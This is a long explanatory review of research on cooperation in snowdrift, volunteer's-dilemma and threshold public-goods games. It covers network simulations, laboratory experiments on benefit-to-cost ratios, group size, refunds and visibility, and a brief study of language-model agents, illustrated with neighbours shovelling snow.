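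Strong selection makes a lone digger less likely to survive the first steps. On the ring that Santos and colleagues simulated, a lone digger with b = 1 and c = 0.5 earns 2.5 and the house next door earns 4. When the two compare payoffs, the digger copies that neighbour 82 per cent of the time at the selection strength of 1 used in the simulations, but only 50.4 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.01. Many lone diggers therefore survive the early steps by luck under weak selection and benefit fully from the later gains, while nearly all of them fail immediately under strong selection. Zhang and colleagues caution that results for weak selection do not in general extend to stronger selection, and that even the ranking of strategies can change. The equations of Wang and colleagues did reproduce the broad pattern of earlier punishment simulations with stronger selection, though not the exact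 boundaries.

Finally, studies measure different things. The table uses Li and colleagues' equation to give the critical b/c for five different questions about a single task, in which all five group members must help and each bears a fixed cost.

| Question | Random groups | Network, death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| Can universal contribution last? | 1 | 1.33 |
| Do contributors pass the head-to-head test? | 5 | 4.46 |
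| Does a lone contributor beat chance? | 15 | 9.05 |
| Do contributors spread if half the people contribute at the start? | 16 | 6.75 |
| Do contributors spread from a very small share? | never | 108 |

The network makes it harder for universal contribution to last but easier for contributors to pass every other test. A simulation that starts with half the population contributing, as most do, would show that this network helps cooperation at a ratio of 10, while a study of whether established cooperation survives at a ratio of 1.2 would show that the network hurts it.

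## Do people in experiments respond to the ratio, the threshold and the group size?

People in laboratory experiments contribute more when the benefit-to-cost ratio is higher, and each person usually volunteers less often in a larger group. Game theory predicts both effects. It also predicts that at b/c = 2 a large group has about an even chance of having no volunteer, but large groups in experiments nearly always have at least one.

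In all the experiments below, people play in separate pairs or groups, without a network.

### Six benefit-to-cost ratios

*If cooperation is likely punish mildly* describes an experiment in which 320 students at Wenzhou University in China played in groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, a student either contributed or stayed idle, and that choice counted in a two-person snowdrift game with each of the other four. Half of the students could not punish each other, and they played at six benefit-to-cost ratios between about 1.06 and 5.5, where the cost is that of a pair's whole job.

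Two students who both contributed got 1 each from their game. The table gives a student's gain per round from contributing instead of staying idle, at two of the six ratios.

| Other contributors in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| b/c = 1.125 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −3.2 |

At b/c = 3, a player earns more by contributing unless all four others contribute, so a stable group has four contributors. At b/c = 1.125, a player earns more by contributing only if nobody else does, so a stable group has one. If all players instead randomize with the same odds, in equilibrium they contribute 80 per cent of the time at the higher ratio and 20 per cent at the lower one.

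The students' choices shifted in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. At b/c = 3, the most common number of contributors was three, one fewer than predicted, and it occurred in about half of all groups. At b/c = 1.125, the most common number was one. About 20 per cent of groups had no contributors, compared with the 33 per cent expected if students chose independently with the predicted probability.

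The ratio also affected how many students always or never contributed. At b/c = 5.5, 10 per cent contributed in every round and nobody stayed idle throughout. At b/c = 1.06, nobody contributed in every round and a quarter stayed idle throughout.

### How large a fine has to be

The other half of the students played at ratios of 3 and 1.125 with a second stage in each round. In that stage, any contributor could pay 1 unit to punish the group's idle members. If at least one did, every idle member lost 2 units in some sessions and 4 in others.

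At b/c = 3, contributions were about 78 per cent with the small fine and 77 per cent with the large one, but the average payoff was lower with the large fine, at about 3.2 per round instead of 3.5. At b/c = 1.125, the small fine raised the most common number of contributors from one to two but lowered the average payoff from about 1.9 to 1.5. The large fine raised the most common number to three and also raised the average payoff.

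The experimenters suggest that small fines may work partly for psychological reasons, but the payoffs offer a simpler explanation. When the other four all contribute, staying idle gains a student 0.8 at b/c = 3 and 3.2 at b/c = 1.125. A fine of 2 exceeds only the first gain, while a fine of 4 exceeds both. But even the large fine did not get everyone to contribute, perhaps because no contributor was sure to impose it. Paying to punish is also a volunteer's dilemma, since one punisher per group is enough.

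### The snowdrift game against the prisoner's dilemma

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) had 96 students at the University of Lausanne play one of two games in anonymous pairs for 12 rounds. The students did not know which round would be the last.

In the snowdrift game, b was 300 and the whole job cost 200, so b/c was 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, which took the donation form, b was 400 and each contributor paid 100, so b/c was 4. Theory predicts that in a single encounter people contribute half the time in the snowdrift game and never in the prisoner's dilemma. The students contributed 48 per cent of the time in the snowdrift game and 29 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The game with the lower ratio had more contributors, so a ratio from one kind of game is a poor guide to behaviour in another.

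The match in the snowdrift game is only limited evidence, because students who tossed a coin would also have contributed half the time. The prize rule may also have affected the results, since only the four highest earners in each game received cash, between 10 and 40 Swiss francs. Kümmerli and colleagues expect other prize rules to change the level of cooperation in both games but not to remove the difference between them.

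### Varying the cost in yeast

The cost of contributing has a similar effect on organisms that do not calculate. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, studied yeast that feeds on sucrose (table sugar). The cells release an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars outside the cell. The cell that made the enzyme captures about 1 per cent of those sugars, and the rest drift away and feed other cells.

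The researchers mixed cells that make the enzyme with cells that lack the gene for it. Enzyme-makers became more common when they were rare and rarer when they were common, so cultures that started with different mixtures ended up with the same one. Replicator dynamics predicts this for the snowdrift game.

To raise the cost, the researchers used enzyme-makers that could not produce histidine, an amino acid cells need to grow, and gave them less histidine. The final share of enzyme-makers fell as the cost rose, and also when the researchers added glucose, which made the enzyme less useful.

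### Group size when one volunteer is enough

In *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (Franzen, 1995), 203 people each made one choice in the volunteer's dilemma on a questionnaire. The experimenter sorted them into groups and paid them afterwards. The benefit was 100 and volunteering cost 50, so b/c was 2. Group sizes ranged from two to 101. The table compares the results, as listed in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005), with the equilibrium for each group size.

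| Group size N | Each person volunteers: predicted | Each person volunteers: observed | Nobody volunteers: predicted | Nobody volunteers: from observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 7 | 11% | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 9 | 8% | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 51 | 1.4% | 20% | 49% | 0% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 35% | 50% | 0% |

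As the theory predicts, people volunteer less in larger groups, at least up to a group size of about seven. Beyond that, the rate levels off between 20 and 35 per cent, while the predicted rate falls towards zero. The chance that nobody volunteers therefore falls with group size, rather than rising as predicted.

The last column gives the calculated chance that all N people abstain if each volunteers at the observed rate, not a count of groups that failed. For a pair, this is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12 per cent. Each rate comes from only about 25 people, so the rises and falls between group sizes of seven and 101 mean little.

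In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) ran a larger test with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who also chose only once. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others, giving benefit-to-cost ratios of 2 and 1.25. The table gives the share who volunteered, with the predicted share in brackets.

| Group size | b/c = 2 | b/c = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% (29%) | 20% (11%) |
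| 15 | 20% (5%) | 11% (1.6%) |
| 39 | 23% (1.8%) | 23% (0.6%) |
| About 100 | 21% (0.7%) | 18% (0.2%) |

In groups of three at the higher ratio, at least one person volunteered in 67 per cent of groups, close to the predicted 65 per cent. At the lower ratio, 41 per cent of groups had a volunteer, against a predicted 28 per cent. All 16 of the larger groups had one, although the theory implies that only about six should have.

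In the large groups, this reliability came with duplicated effort. In the group of 92, where volunteering cost 8 euros, about 17 people paid when one would have been enough. Even so, the group earned 86 per cent of the maximum possible, and more than four times what the equilibrium predicts.

The higher cost significantly reduced volunteering only in groups of three. Kopányi-Peuker also reviews smaller experiments with mixed results on cost. Healy and Pate found that a higher cost reduced volunteering in groups of two and six, while Hillenbrand and Winter found no systematic effect in groups of three.

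People who choose only once can't learn from experience, so they might get closer to the equilibrium with practice. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, had people play 20 rounds in groups of two, three, six, nine and 12. Individuals again volunteered less often in larger groups, and larger groups were again less likely to have no volunteer.

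People can also wait for someone else to volunteer. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer. Someone volunteered in about 84 per cent of the groups, but in two thirds of those groups only at the last moment.

### Why large groups find a volunteer

Goeree and Holt explain the pattern with quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, and err less often when more is at stake. In its most common form, a person volunteers with probability

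1/(1 + e^(−gain/μ)),

where the gain is b times the chance that nobody else volunteers, minus c. The number μ measures how noisy the choices are. With μ close to zero people follow the ordinary equilibrium, and with a very large μ they toss a coin. In equilibrium, the probability that goes into the calculation of the gain must equal the one that comes out of the formula.

With Franzen's payoffs, b = 100 and c = 50, people would volunteer 50 per cent of the time in a pair, 34 per cent in a group of five and 25 per cent in a group of 101 if μ were 45. The chance that nobody volunteers would be 25 per cent in the pair, 13 per cent in the group of five and practically zero in the group of 101. Volunteering never lowers a person's expected payoff by more than c, whatever the group size, so the probability of volunteering never drops below a fixed minimum, which is 25 per cent here. With any fixed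 minimum above zero, the chance that nobody volunteers approaches zero as the group grows.

Noise moves the prediction towards one half, which also fits the results from the Wenzhou students. Compared with the prediction, they contributed less at the high ratio and left fewer groups without contributors at the low one. Noise cannot move the prediction past one half, so it does not by itself explain why people in Franzen's pairs and groups of three volunteered 65 and 58 per cent of the time, though the samples were small enough that the excess could be chance.

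Goeree and colleagues found large and persistent differences in how often individuals volunteered. Bergstrom and colleagues found a minority who would rather help than leave it to others. Such a minority puts the same kind of floor under success rates as noise does, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations from success rates alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, one cooperator cannot secure the full benefit for the group. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had groups of different sizes play this game repeatedly in continuous time. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, no cooperation and a lone deviation the same at every size, and larger groups still cooperated less.

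### When several people must contribute

When a job needs several people, one equilibrium is for exactly the required number to contribute.

van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, tested whether groups find that outcome. Each person could give a fixed sum, and the whole group received a reward if a set number of people gave. Groups that could not talk fell short 35 per cent of the time. Slightly more than half of those that succeeded had too many contributors, so fewer than a third of the silent groups got the number exactly right.

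Groups that could talk always succeeded, with almost no waste. They decided how many contributors they needed and named them. Van de Kragt and colleagues attribute this success to each named person knowing that the group will fail without them. The agreement needs no enforcement, as the theory of assigned roles predicts.

Goeree and Holt add that the silent groups succeeded less often when the rules required more contributors, and their noisy model gives the same result. For a group of ten with b = 6, a cost of 1 for each contributor and μ = 1, the model predicts the following.

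| Threshold | Each person contributes | The group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 56% | 62% |
| 8 | 27% | almost never |

People first contribute more to meet a higher threshold and then give up. Without noise, random groups with a threshold of eight could sustain contributions at any b/c above about 3.3. Here b/c is 6, but with this much noise the outcome with many contributors disappears.

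### The step return

To compare threshold experiments with different rules, Croson and Marks (2000) proposed the step return, which is the group's total benefit divided by the smallest total cost of getting the job done:

step return = (N × b)/(M × c),

where c is one contributor's cost. A street of five that needs three diggers at b/c = 4 has a step return of 20/3, or about 6.7. A step return above 1 means that the job is worth doing for the group as a whole.

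Croson and Marks pooled earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and then ran their own with low, medium and high step returns. In both, people contributed more when the step return was higher. Groups typically reached the threshold around 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

Goeree and Holt accept the step return only with reservations, because it combines four quantities. In their model, contributions rise when b goes up or c goes down, but not always when the group grows or the threshold falls. In the example above, raising the threshold from three to five cuts the step return from 20 to 12, while contributions rise from 43 to 56 per cent. In the exact equilibria, too, a higher threshold lowers the step return but raises the stable share of contributors. Changing the step return through the benefit therefore tests something different from changing it through the threshold.

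Multiplying b and c by the same factor changes neither the benefit-to-cost ratio nor the step return, so theory predicts no change in behaviour. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, tested this with 16 four-player games with thresholds from one to four. The size of the stakes made no difference, and neither did describing the game in terms of losses instead of gains.

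### What a refund changes

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports the most detailed test of rewards, thresholds and refunds. The experiment ran 45 sessions with groups of ten business and economics students in Canada. In each round everyone received 10 tokens and decided how many to put towards a target of 25, 50 or 75, and everyone got a reward if the group reached it. Most sessions lasted 25 rounds and a few lasted 14.

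Suppose the target is 50 tokens and the reward is 20 tokens each. If all ten people give 5 tokens, each ends with 25. If the group falls short, someone who gave 5 is left with 5. With a money-back guarantee, that person gets the 5 tokens back and ends with 10, the same as someone who gave nothing. The refund removes the risk of a wasted contribution but not the temptation to free-ride, because a person who gives nothing while the others reach the target ends with 30.

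The table adds up the sessions with a target of 50 in which people could give any amount.

| Reward per person | Step return | Successful rounds without refunds | Successful rounds with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 of 50 | 7 of 25 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 9 of 75 | 5 of 25 |
| 20 | 4 | 13 of 64 | 11 of 25 |
| 30 | 6 | 12 of 50 | 15 of 25 |
| 40 | 8 | 24 of 50 | not tested |

Equal contributions of 5 tokens are an equilibrium whenever the reward is at least 5, so success is theoretically possible in every row, but the theory does not predict which equilibrium a group will reach. In practice, the size of the reward mattered a great deal.

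Groups with identical payoffs also sometimes ended up giving very different amounts, as expected if there is a tipping point. At a reward of 30 without refunds, one group gave an average of 53 tokens in the first five rounds and 51 in the last five, while another group's average fell from 39 to 6.

Refunds mattered most when the target was high. With a target of 75, groups without refunds succeeded in 6 of 75 rounds, and groups with refunds in 24 of 100. Refunds raised the amounts offered much more than they raised success. One group offered 72 tokens on average over 25 rounds and reached the target only twice. With a refund, contributors get their tokens back if the group falls just short, so nobody has a strong reason to add the last few. This may partly explain why Jacobson and Spraggon found only a weak effect of automatic refunds.

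Cadsby and Maynes also found that groups did better when members could give any amount than when they had to give all 10 tokens or none. When members can give any amount, they can reach the target exactly by giving equal shares. Under the all-or-nothing rule, reaching it exactly requires five people to give everything and five to give nothing, and groups that can't talk have no obvious way to decide who gives. This favours cooperation on jobs that neighbours can divide evenly, such as shovelling.

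A threshold alone does not solve free-riding. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) added a threshold to a public goods game played only once. Groups often failed to coordinate, and thresholds that the experimenters imposed did not help or made matters worse.

### When failure costs people what they kept

In the games described so far, a group that fails gains nothing. In a collective-risk game, its members may also lose the money they did not contribute. Milinski and colleagues designed the game as a model of dangerous climate change (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008).

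Each of six students received 40 euros and put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds. Nobody got their contributions back. If the group collected 120 euros, an average of 20 each, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

A student who gives a fair share in a successful group keeps 20 euros, while one who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps 40 euros with some probability and otherwise nothing.

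| Chance of losing everything after failure | Average kept if nobody gives | Kept if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 euros | 20 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 36 euros | 20 euros | 0 of 10 |

The students gave more when the risk was higher, as the payoffs imply. But even at a 90 per cent risk, where giving a fair share leaves people five times better off than giving nothing, half the groups missed the target. They collected 118 euros on average, 2 euros short.

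## Does the network change what people do in experiments?

A network clearly changes what people do in experiments when it determines who can see that somebody has already contributed, or whose work a person benefits from. In the prisoner's dilemma, one set of experiments found that fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation, but a larger experiment found that they made no difference.

### Seeing who has already contributed

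*Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination* (Choi, Gale and colleagues, 2008) reports the closest laboratory case to a street that needs several diggers. In the experiment, 420 students at Princeton and Berkeley played in groups of three. Each student had one token, worth 50 cents, and if at least two of the three gave up their tokens, everyone received two tokens. The threshold was two, and b/c was 2, where c is one contributor's cost. Anyone who gave a token in a group that fell short lost it.

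Each round had three turns, and nobody could take a token back. The network determined whose earlier choices each person could see, but did not affect who benefited. Students kept the same position for 25 rounds but had new partners in each round.

If no player can see any other, this is the fixed-cost threshold game played once. When two of three people must help, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 is exactly the critical ratio for a mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium each person helps with probability one half, so half the groups succeed. In the experiment, 52 per cent of groups succeeded.

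Without links, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. A single link can remove this equilibrium. Suppose that A can see B, and that all three people plan to give nothing. If B gives on the first turn anyway, A sees this and knows that C has not given. A's token will now decide the outcome, so A gains by giving it. B can foresee this, so B does better by giving first.

| Who can see whom | Groups that succeeded | Exactly two people gave | All three gave |
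|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 52% | 40% | 11% |
| A and B see each other | 59% | 44% | 14% |
| B and C both see A | 64% | 46% | 18% |
| A sees B | 66% | 46% | 20% |
| A sees B, and B sees C | 70% | 57% | 13% |
| Everyone sees everyone | 70% | 51% | 19% |
| A sees both B and C | 76% | 68% | 8% |

In the best arrangement, one person (A) could see the other two (B and C). A usually waited until the last turn, then gave 89 per cent of the time if exactly one of the others had given, 7 per cent if neither had, and 4 per cent if both had. Most groups that failed did so because B and C each waited for the other to give first. In 118 of the 575 games, neither had given by the end of the second turn, and only four of those groups succeeded.

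When A saw B and B saw C, people also tended to act in order. C gave on the first turn 66 per cent of the time. B gave on the second turn 54 per cent of the time after seeing C give, and 12 per cent otherwise. A gave in only 27 per cent of games, which was reasonable because B and C were usually enough.

More visibility did not always help groups. When A and B could see each other, each had a reason to go first and a reason to wait, and in 42 per cent of games at least one of them never gave. When all three players could see each other, groups succeeded less often than when A alone could see the others, and games in which all three gave were more than twice as common. The average payoff was about 1.5 tokens with no links, 1.8 with all links and 2.0 when A could see B and C, compared with a maximum possible group average of 2.33.

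Choi and colleagues conclude that unequal positions help people coordinate by suggesting who should go first and who should wait. In experiments by van de Kragt and colleagues, groups that could talk solved the same problem by naming the contributors. The evidence for the ranking of the networks is weaker than the evidence for these roles, because Choi and colleagues did not design their study to compare success rates and the same students appear in many games. Results also differed between campuses. When A saw B and B saw C, exactly two people gave in 65 per cent of games at Princeton and 49 per cent at Berkeley.

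### Which neighbours do the work

In the best-shot game, people benefit only from their own work or a neighbour's, whereas in the experiment above everyone in the group benefited from the same job. The game has many equilibria, and theory does not predict which one people will reach.

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, had 40 people in Innsbruck play it for 40 rounds in groups of five, with new partners and positions each round. The benefit was 100 and contributing cost 50, so b/c was again 2. Everyone knew the network and their own place in it. The first of the three networks was a line of five people, A to E. The second added a link between B and D, so B, C and D were all linked to each other. The third was the second without the link between C and D.

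On the line, the group earns 400 if only B and D contribute, and 350 if A, C and E contribute instead. Both are equilibria, but people moved towards the second on all three networks. About 88 per cent of individual choices fitted it. The whole group matched it exactly in 37 per cent of cases in the first 20 rounds and 68 per cent in the last 20.

People therefore paid for an extra contributor, and Charness and colleagues think they did so for security. If C stops while A and E go on contributing, only C loses the benefit, and C can restore it by starting again. If B stops while D goes on, A and B both lose it, and each may wait for the other to contribute. Bramoullé and Kranton predicted a similar preference for equilibria with more contributors when people can adjust their effort by small amounts. In this experiment, people showed that preference even though they could only choose whether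 or not to contribute.

Another 80 people played the same game knowing only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. The table compares their behaviour with the equilibrium when the network with three mutual neighbours had a 20 or 80 per cent chance.

| Number of neighbours | 20% chance: predicted | 20% chance: contributed | 80% chance: predicted | 80% chance: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
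| 1 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 10% |

This supports the prediction of Galeotti and colleagues that people with many neighbours leave the work to people with few. It also supports their less obvious claim that someone with two neighbours becomes more willing to contribute when the network has more links.

Charness and colleagues also tested a game in which an inactive person earned 50 for certain and an active person earned 33.33 for each active neighbour. Acting therefore earned more only if at least two neighbours acted. This game has a threshold but no free-riding, since an inactive person gains nothing from other people's activity. It resembles a stag hunt in which each person hunts only with their neighbours.

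On the line and on the third network, nobody acts in equilibrium, and 96 per cent of choices fitted that. On the network with three mutual neighbours, it is also an equilibrium for those three to act, and they did so 74 per cent of the time. One extra link therefore made cooperation possible. But when people knew only that there was an 80 per cent chance they were on this network, those with two neighbours acted 31 per cent of the time and those with three 51 per cent. Most attempts to coordinate failed when people could not be sure that their neighbours had two others to count on.

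In further experiments with groups of five and 20, people more often reached the productive equilibrium of this game when the network had more links or more triangles. Triangles help because each person needs the same few neighbours to act together. In the best-shot game, one contributor is enough, so this overlap does not help in the same way.

### When people can do part of the work

*Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) tested Bramoullé and Kranton's richer model, in which people choose how much to do. The 300 participants in Utrecht played in groups of four on six networks, including a line, a circle and a star. They kept the same partners and positions for 20 rounds on each network. In each round, each person invested any amount from 0 to 1 and benefited from the total that they and their neighbours invested.

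This game has no threshold because every extra unit adds something. The first small unit was worth twice its cost to the person who invested it, and each person wanted a total of exactly 1 in their own neighbourhood.

Groups rarely reached an equilibrium. Their four choices formed an exact one in 2.4 per cent of cases, and in 5.4 per cent if each person could be off by 0.1. Chance would give about 0.05 per cent. In 17 per cent of decisions, though, a person's investment was exactly right given what their neighbours invested in the same round.

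Charness and colleagues saw far more equilibrium play, partly because their game was easier. Their five players each chose whether to contribute, so there were only 32 possible outcomes, and four of those are equilibria on the line network. When four players each choose among 101 amounts, there are more than 100 million possible outcomes.

The few equilibria that groups did reach fit the theory of stability. A group stayed in the same exact equilibrium for at least three rounds in only five cases, four on the star and one on a network with five of the six possible links. In all five, each person who invested nothing had at least two neighbours who each invested the full amount. In every equilibrium that groups reached on the star, the three outer people invested and the hub did not, although having only the hub invest would have cost a third as much.

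On average, hubs on the star network invested 0.34 and earned 66 points a round, while the outer people invested 0.56 and earned 24. Across all the networks, people with more neighbours invested less.

Extra links raised earnings in this experiment. The average payoff was about 34 points on the star and the line, which have three links, and 41 when everyone was linked to everyone else. The theory predicts an increase here because the payoffs made the gain from sharing large enough, although Bramoullé and Kranton showed that an extra link can lower the total. Some of the differences between networks disappeared in the last five rounds, as people with two or more neighbours cut their investments.

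### Testing the rule for pairs

In a threshold game, people who know what their neighbours will do can tell whether their own work is needed. In a prisoner's dilemma, staying idle earns a person at least as much in any single round, whatever the neighbours do, so a network can raise cooperation only if people copy successful neighbours or treat neighbours as those neighbours have treated them.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested the rule that contributors do well if b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They used the donation game, which has no threshold. Each person had a position on a ring and was linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. In each round, a person either did nothing or paid 10 units per neighbour to give each of them b units. Everyone then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

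In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation remained high and stable when the neighbours stayed the same, but fell over time when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours (k). Each of the nine combinations had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds. In the three combinations where b/c was above k, cooperation stopped falling in the second half of the game. In the other six, including those where b/c equalled k, it kept falling. Contributors ended up next to other contributors only when b/c was above k, and in those combinations non-contributors no longer earned significantly more than contributors. Reshuffled groups with the same ratios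 lost their cooperation again.

In rings this small, the theoretical critical ratio is higher than k. With 24 people, it is about 2.2 for two neighbours and 5.5 for four. All three successful combinations still exceed it, although the one with four neighbours and a ratio of 6 does so only narrowly.

Two years earlier, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) had reached the opposite conclusion with 1,229 people in schools across Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with between two and 16 neighbours each. From each contributing neighbour, a person got 7 if they also contributed and 10 if they stayed idle. They got nothing from an idle neighbour. This game has no threshold either.

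Cooperation began at around 60 per cent, dropped quickly to 40 and then drifted down to about 30 per cent. The pattern was almost identical on both networks, although simulations had suggested that cooperation would be much higher on the uneven one. When the researchers gave the same people new neighbours in every round, cooperation started at the lower level and stayed low. People with many neighbours cooperated about as much as people with few.

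### Why the results differ

One explanation, from Rand and colleagues, is that most earlier experiments used benefit-to-cost ratios too low for their networks. The table shows experiments from their review, including an earlier one by Rand and work led by Traulsen, Cassar, Grujić and Wang. For games that do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost, Rand and colleagues calculate an equivalent ratio from the four payoffs. None of the games in the table has a threshold.

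| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours per person | Is the ratio above the number of neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand's earlier experiment | 2 | 3.25 on average | no |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.2 | 5 | no |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | no, equal |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | yes |
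| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes |

The low ratio could explain why Suri and Watts (2011) found that network structure made little difference. Their experiment was also the only group game in the table. People played a public goods game with their neighbours, so contributors got back part of what they gave, and Rand and colleagues had to convert the payoffs into an effective ratio. The pairwise rule is therefore only a rough guide to this experiment.

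The benefit-to-cost ratio cannot explain the Spanish result, because it was high enough on both networks. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran only one network of each kind, so chance events in a single run could have shaped each result. That concern is fair for one network, but it is less persuasive when two very different networks, with about 600 people each, followed nearly the same path.

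The rule also assumes that people copy neighbours who earn more, but the Spanish data contradict this. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed people their neighbours' payoffs and found that differences in payoff did not predict what they did next. People responded to their neighbours' actions instead. Those who had just contributed were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had contributed too, while those who had not hardly responded, or took advantage of cooperative neighbours. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. If people behave this way, simulations based on copying successful neighbours are unlikely to predict their choices well.

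Reciprocity could also produce the pattern that Rand and colleagues found. Contributing costs a person with k neighbours k times c, and one neighbour's contribution is worth b, so when b/c is above k, a person more than recovers the cost if contributing keeps just one neighbour contributing. At a ratio of 6, a person with two neighbours spends 20 units to contribute and gets back 60 if this sustains one neighbour's contribution. A person with six neighbours spends 60 and gets back 60, so they only break even.

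Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play alone cannot explain cooperation, because cooperation declined among people with fixed neighbours whenever the benefit-to-cost ratio was too low. But reciprocity would also be weaker in those cases, so their experiments do not separate reciprocity from imitation. Their results show that cooperation depends on the payoffs and the number of neighbours together, at least over 15 rounds online and 50 in the laboratory.

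People on fixed networks also make one choice for all their neighbours, so if they stop helping an idle neighbour, they stop helping the cooperative ones too. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), people who could frequently change their links dropped idle partners, linked to contributors and kept cooperation high.

### Language models and farmers

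A November 2025 simulation, *NetworkGames*, placed 50 language-model agents on networks and had them play the two-person snowdrift game with their neighbours for 20 rounds. One contributor was enough to do the job, and the payoffs corresponded to a b/c of 1.25, where c is the cost of the whole job. Cooperation was highest, at 57 per cent, on a regular network where everyone had four neighbours, and ranged from 44 to 50 per cent on three less regular networks. The paper suggests that triangles on the regular network protected groups of contributors, but by its own measurements that network had the least clustering of the four. The agents ran mainly on one small model, and each had an assigned personality type. The results are evidence about how such models respond to prompts, not about how people behave.

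As evidence from outside the laboratory, Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite a 1995 study by Foster and Rosenzweig of farmers trying a new technology. Farmers experimented less when their neighbours experimented more, which is the free-riding that Bramoullé and Kranton's model predicts. Farmers can learn from a neighbour's trial, just as people who share a path benefit when one of them shovels it.

Such field evidence cannot easily show that the network itself caused the behaviour. Charness and colleagues note that many influences act at once outside the laboratory and that measurements contain errors. Neighbouring farms also share soil and weather, and neighbouring households share snow. The researchers chose the benefit and the cost in the experiments, so the results show how people respond to a given ratio but not what ratio households on a real street face.
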